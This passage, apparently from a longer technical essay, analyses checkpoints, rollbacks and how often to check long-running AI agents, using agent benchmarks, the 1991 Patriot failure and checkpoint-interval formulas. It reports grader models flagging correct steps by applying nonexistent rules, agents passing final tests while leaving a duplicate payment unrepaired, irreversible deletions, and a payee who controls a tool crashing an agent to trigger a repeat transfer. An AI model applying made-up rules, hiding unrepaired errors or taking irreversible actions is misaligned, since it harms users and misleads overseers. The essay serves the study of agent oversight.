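A rollback can even repeat the harm, because the agent loses its record of what it did. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers money just before a crash. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays again. A bank can normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the model generates a new number the second time, so the bank accepts the payment. A dishonest payee who controls one of the agent's tools could cause the crash deliberately.

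Some systems record a compensating action for each external change, such as a refund for a payment, and carry it out during a rollback. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that this works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. For example, a system can't undo an email that a customer has already read.

### How much rollback helps

Zhuang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks they designed. It completed 62.2% of them when it always continued from where it was and 87.8% when it could rewind. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, the ability to rewind raised the completion rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. Restarting from the beginning with notes from earlier attempts lowered the rate to 70.8%.

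The first result probably overstates the benefit for an overnight run. After each failed submission, a checking program reported which requirement the agent had missed, so the agent always had a signal that something was wrong. Even with this help, the agent recovered in only 8% of 50 repeatedly failing runs when it carried on and in 30% when it rewound.

Rolling back only part of the state can be worse than not rolling back. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the context but left the files as they were, the success rate fell to 43.9%. When they restored both but left out the agent's note, the rate was 51.2%.

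Badly judged rollbacks also do harm. Yu and colleagues compared their system with an older rollback method on three sets of tasks. The older method lowered DeepSeek-V3's average success rate from 62.9% to 47.7%, while theirs raised it to 69.4%. On the science tasks, the older method rolled back about three times per task and theirs about once.

Without a saved state to return to, agents seldom repair the damage from an error. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 real errors by agents and had 12 models continue from the moment after each one. A full recovery meant correcting the error, finishing the task and, in tasks with a user, telling the user about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered fully in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with repair instructions. Telling the models that an error had occurred, or even where, made almost no difference to most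 of them.

An agent can finish a task without repairing its mistakes. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the final test still contained the original error, including some with a duplicate payment.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

A checkpoint is useful after something has gone wrong, but some machines need regular restarts to keep working properly. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area never fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the system ran, and the battery had been on for more than 100 hours.

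The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from start-up. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted this count with only 24 bits of precision, which caused a small error that grew in proportion to the running time. The error was 0.0034 seconds after one hour, 0.0275 after eight and 0.3433 after 100. By then the radar was searching 687 metres from the right place. After about 20 hours, the error was already large enough for the radar to lose a Scud.

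Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The Army had received Israeli data on 11 February that showed a noticeable shift after eight hours, but officials did not use the data to work out when the system would fail. Ten days later, they warned Patriot users about "very long run times" without saying how long, because they assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

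Many programs degrade as they run, for example by failing to release memory they no longer need. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed in *Software rejuvenation* that such programs be stopped and restarted in a clean state, preferably when few people are using them. Hiroshima University's *When should long-running software be restarted?* explains that a restart can come so early that it interrupts a healthy service, or so late that the service fails first.

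*Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation* (Garg, Huang and colleagues) combines planned restarts, which prevent failures, with checkpoints, which limit the loss from them. The two can conflict because a checkpoint may save the fault that a restart would clear. If the Patriot's crew had restored a saved state that included the clock count, the timing error would have returned. Likewise, restoring an agent's checkpoint brings back any misleading text that was in its context when the harness saved it. A context reset is closer to a planned restart, but it can lose the user's rules.

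### Working out how often to check

The right interval between checks depends on how often errors occur, how much damage they do and how many resources a check uses. Suppose that errors start at a rate of r per hour, that each one does damage worth d for every hour it goes unnoticed, and that a check uses resources worth c. The harness checks the work every T hours, and each check finds every error.

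Checks then cost c/T per hour. An error is equally likely to start at any point between two checks, so it lasts T/2 hours on average and costs d × T/2. With r errors starting per hour, the total hourly cost is:

c/T + r·d·T/2

A longer interval makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−c/T² + r·d/2 = 0, so T = √(2c/(r·d))

For the database task, we can measure both the burden of checks and the damage from errors in hours of the agent's work. If an error starts once every 20 hours on average (r = 0.05), a check is equivalent to six minutes of lost work (c = 0.1), and each hour of unnoticed error spoils an hour of work (d = 1), the best interval between checks is √(0.2/0.05), or two hours.

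| Time between checks | Hourly cost of checks | Hourly cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.400 | 0.006 | 0.406 |
| 1 hour | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 2 hours | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 hours | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| 12 hours | 0.008 | 0.300 | 0.308 |

Checking every 15 minutes would cost more than leaving the agent alone all night. But an interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the cost by only a quarter, so an engineer can work with rough estimates. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so a model that makes a quarter as many errors can go twice as long between checks.

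The rate r should count only errors that last. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B later corrected about 19% of its wrong steps without help, whereas the stronger agents that Duan and colleagues studied corrected about half of their errors. If an agent quickly fixes half of its errors, the best interval rises from 2 hours to about 2.8.

Real checks also miss some errors. If each check has an independent 50% chance of finding an error, the error survives one check on average, so it lasts an average of T/2 + T, or 1.5T. The hourly cost becomes c/T + 1.5·r·d·T, and the best interval is now √(c/(1.5·r·d)), about 1.2 hours. Less reliable checks therefore need to be more frequent.

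Checks that do harm should come less often. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models grading an agent's work sometimes mark correct steps as wrong because they apply rules that don't exist. If one check in ten wrongly throws away four hours of good work, the average loss is 0.4 hours per check, which raises c from 0.1 to 0.5. The best interval is then about 4.5 hours if checks catch every error, or about 2.6 hours if they also miss some.

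### Saving work and checking it

The two-hour answer comes from the same formula that computer engineers have used for half a century to decide how often a long computing job should save its state in case of a crash. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) gives the best interval as √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). Here c is the time to save, 1/r is the average time between failures, and d is 1. Young's example was a computer that took 15 seconds to save its state and failed about every 14.7 hours, which gave an interval of 21 minutes.

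Young assumed that people notice a failure almost as soon as it happens, as they would a crash. Under that assumption, every checkpoint is sound, and the job loses only the work done since the last one. But an agent's error can go unnoticed while the harness saves several more checkpoints, all of which contain it. The harness therefore has to keep old checkpoints, and a recent one is of little use until someone has checked the work in it.

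If the harness saves the state only when it checks the work, a rollback also discards the good work done before the error started. The average loss per error doubles, so the best interval in the example falls from 2 hours to about 1.4. Saving every few minutes avoids this loss if the reviewer can tell which save came just before the error. Finding that save gets harder as runs get longer. On the longest runs in AgentProcessBench, models' accuracy at finding the first error fell more than their accuracy at judging individual steps.

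### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The formula assumes that an error is as likely in the tenth hour as in the first. Ord (2025) proposed something similar for the tasks METR uses, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount.

An error rate of 0.05 per hour gives a half-life of ln(2)/0.05, or about 14 hours, close to the 17.4-hour horizon of Claude Mythos Preview. But Ord measures hours by how long a person would need for the task. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, 0.05 errors per human hour becomes 0.25 per hour of actual running time, and the best interval between checkpoints falls to about 54 minutes. A schedule based on the human working day could therefore be much too slow for an agent.

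A constant rate also implies that the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. For Mythos Preview, the predicted 80% horizon is 5.6 hours, but METR estimated about 3.1. The estimates are imprecise, but both are below the prediction.

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the constant-rate model. If k were 0.6, about 23% of the errors in a 12-hour run would start in the first hour, compared with 8% at a constant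 rate, so it would make sense to check early and leave longer gaps later.

The apparent fall in the failure rate may only reflect differences between tasks, a possibility Ord had raised in 2025. Suppose an agent attempts 50 hard tasks, each with a 50% chance of failure per hour, and 50 easy ones, each with a 10% chance. In the first hour, 30% of the attempts fail. Easy tasks then make up a larger share of the surviving attempts, so 24% fail in the second hour and 19% in the third. The overall rate drops even though the rate for each task stays the same.

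Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the question cannot be settled from curves like Hamilton's, because the same curve can come from tasks on which the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises. Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations, with the same first 24 steps presented either as a whole task or as the first half of a 48-step task. In the first experiment, the model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers the models had to read.

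When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and presented the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate returned to about what it was on the short task. This is good evidence for combining a check with a fresh start, at least in arithmetic. However, the model restarted from a result known to be correct, and an agent moving a database would have such a result only if something had verified its work.

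### When the formula gives the wrong answer

Errors can make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks by hand and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures looked like cases where an agent's earlier mistakes led to new ones. They describe these judgments as subjective. If the error rate in the database task rose from 0.05 to 0.2 during the night, the best interval between checkpoints would fall from two hours to one, so a schedule set in the evening would have too few checkpoints by morning.

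Blind spots matter more, because extra checks do not remove them. Suppose again that checks find half of all errors, but now they always find one kind and never find the other. In a 12-hour run, an error of the second kind lasts six hours on average, however often the harness checks. The schedule affects only errors of the first kind, which occur at a rate of 0.025, so the best interval is about 2.8 hours. If each check instead had an independent 50% chance of finding any error, the best interval would be 1.2 hours.

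The undetectable errors would cost 0.15 per hour, more than the checks and all the other errors together. The money would be better spent on a different kind of check, such as comparing the dates with the old welcome emails.

METR's data suggest that failures depend heavily on the task. Zhao cites an analysis of sets of repeated runs by the same model on the same task. In 83% of the sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Different models can also share weaknesses. No model ever corrected 12 of the 57 errors for which Dokme and colleagues had demonstrated a fix, even with repair instructions. Nine of the 12 came from tasks that only the open-weight models attempted, so a stronger model might have done better.

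The formula also assumes that damage builds up steadily and stops when a check finds the error. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 runs step by step and could identify exactly when repair became impossible for nine errors. In all nine cases, the mistaken action itself made repair impossible, so more frequent checks would not have helped. Another 14 errors were still repairable when the run ended, so a check at that point would have been soon enough.

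If the agent has a one in 10,000 chance each hour of making a deletion that loses 1,000 hours of work, this adds an average loss of 0.1 hours of work per hour, however often the agent is checked. That is as much as the total hourly loss under the best schedule in the example. A review gate before each deletion could reduce this added loss. So could a full copy of the old database, made before the run starts and stored where the agent has no permission to change it, because the programmer could then undo a wrongful deletion in the morning, as with other errors.
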